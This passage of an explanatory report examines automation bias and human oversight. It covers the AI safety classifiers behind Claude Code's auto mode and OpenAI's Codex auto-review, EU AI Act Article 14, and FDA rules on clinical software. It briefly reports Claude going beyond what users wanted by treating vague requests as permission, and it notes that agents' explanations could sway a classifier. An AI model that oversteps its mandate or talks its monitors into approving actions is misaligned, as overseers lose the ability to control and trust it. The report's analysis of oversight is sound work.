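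The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands from the tester study. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved and missed 6 that they had blocked. In an earlier evaluation, it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions. It also missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, often because it treated a vague request as permission. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

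Anthropic's classifier receives only the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes. Anthropic removed Claude's own messages so that its explanations could not lead the classifier to approve a bad action. Including those messages and the results of Claude's actions also made the classifier perform worse on overeager actions. A fluent justification can sway people in a similar way, which is a reason to show human reviewers the action before the agent's explanation of it.

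OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar arrangement for its coding agent, Codex. The agent works freely within set limits, and a second agent reviews requests to go beyond them. OpenAI reported that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than with manual approval, and that the reviewing agent approves about 99 per cent of requests.

One of OpenAI's tests compared the reviewer's decisions with requests that users had approved. This is a reasonable way to measure how often the reviewer would obstruct users, but agreeing with people who approve almost everything would not show that the reviewer is safe. OpenAI measured safety separately, partly with artificial examples of dangerous actions.

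Both companies have in effect shifted many decisions from people to automation. Tired users get fewer requests, but they still have to handle the cases that the automation can't resolve. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. By then, a user who has not been following the work may lack the context to judge the next command. The tester study did not measure how well people handle these rarer requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

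### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. These include systems used in areas such as education and asylum, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

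- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of a possible tendency to over-rely on its output, which the law calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output
- interrupt the system

These duties don't apply yet. Under the amending regulation that the EU adopted in July 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

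The same regulation includes a broader AI literacy duty. Providers and the organisations that use their systems must take measures to develop their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to competent people, but the specific duty about awareness of automation bias applies to providers, which build the systems. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties, because automation bias also depends on the user's motivation and on the organisation where the user works. A provider can add a notice to its software, for example, but it can't hire another pathologist or reduce the number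 of slides waiting.

The duty would also be hard to enforce. To prove that automation bias had affected a decision, a court or regulator would need to know what an unbiased person would have decided, which is often impossible to establish. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for applying the Act should refer to current research on automation bias.

### How the FDA treats urgent decisions

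The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria. One is that professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets these criteria.

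According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the FDA holds that automation bias increases in urgent situations because users don't have enough time to consider other information. Software intended for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the independent-review criterion and remains a medical device under FDA oversight. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems, but it would regulate similar software that predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

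The FDA is more confident about the effect of urgency than the evidence supports, since experiments with time limits have had mixed results. The rule still makes sense as a precaution, because a professional with no time to examine the basis for a recommendation can't check it effectively, whether or not time pressure makes over-reliance more common.

A weakness of the rule is that it depends on the decision the software is intended for, while strain also depends on the workplace. In one of the FDA's examples, software for kidney failure can be exempt partly because the professional is expected to have enough time to understand the guidelines behind it. A doctor with 20 patients waiting may not have that time, even though the decision isn't urgent. The pathologist's software would be a device regardless, because software that analyses medical images can't qualify for the exemption.

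The FDA also treats a ranked list of options as a way to support a professional's judgment without replacing it. But the radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues followed wrong advice much more often when they saw a ranked list than when they saw a single diagnosis.

The agency advises developers to describe how they built and tested their software, to identify missing or unexpected patient data, and to put the information that matters most for the decision first. Putting that information first should help a busy user most, because it makes the advice easier to check. A plain-language account of the testing may help a hospital decide whether to buy the software, but a doctor is unlikely to read it between patients.

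### Whether awareness reduces over-reliance

The EU's approach depends more than the other on users knowing about their own bias. Its best support is Skitka's simulator experiment, in which busy crews who were taught about automation bias and how to avoid it followed fewer wrong instructions but made just as many omission errors. Those crews received much more explanation than a line of text on a screen would give.

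The hiring experiment and the trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, among others, had less encouraging results. Most of the Emory clinicians already believed over-reliance was a risk, so another warning would add little. Marking a doubtful recommendation would at least give them a reason to check it.

Other parts of Article 14 fit the evidence better. Tools that help people interpret an output could make it easier to check, and information about a system's limits could help users recognise cases where it often fails. For some biometric identification systems, the Act requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. In Skitka's experiment, adding a second crew member made no detectable difference, but both people watched the same displays together. Separate checks should work better, provided the second person doesn't defer to the first.

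If providers and regulators treat the awareness duty as a documentation requirement, a company could comply by issuing a notice that changes nobody's behaviour. Car safety investigators instead asked Ford to change how its system detects inattention. A regulator of medical or hiring software could similarly ask for the results of a test in which staff with a normal workload receive some advice that the testers know is wrong. This would avoid the difficulty that Laux and Ruschemeier describe, because the testers would know the right answers in advance. It would also show whether users who know about automation bias still follow the wrong advice.
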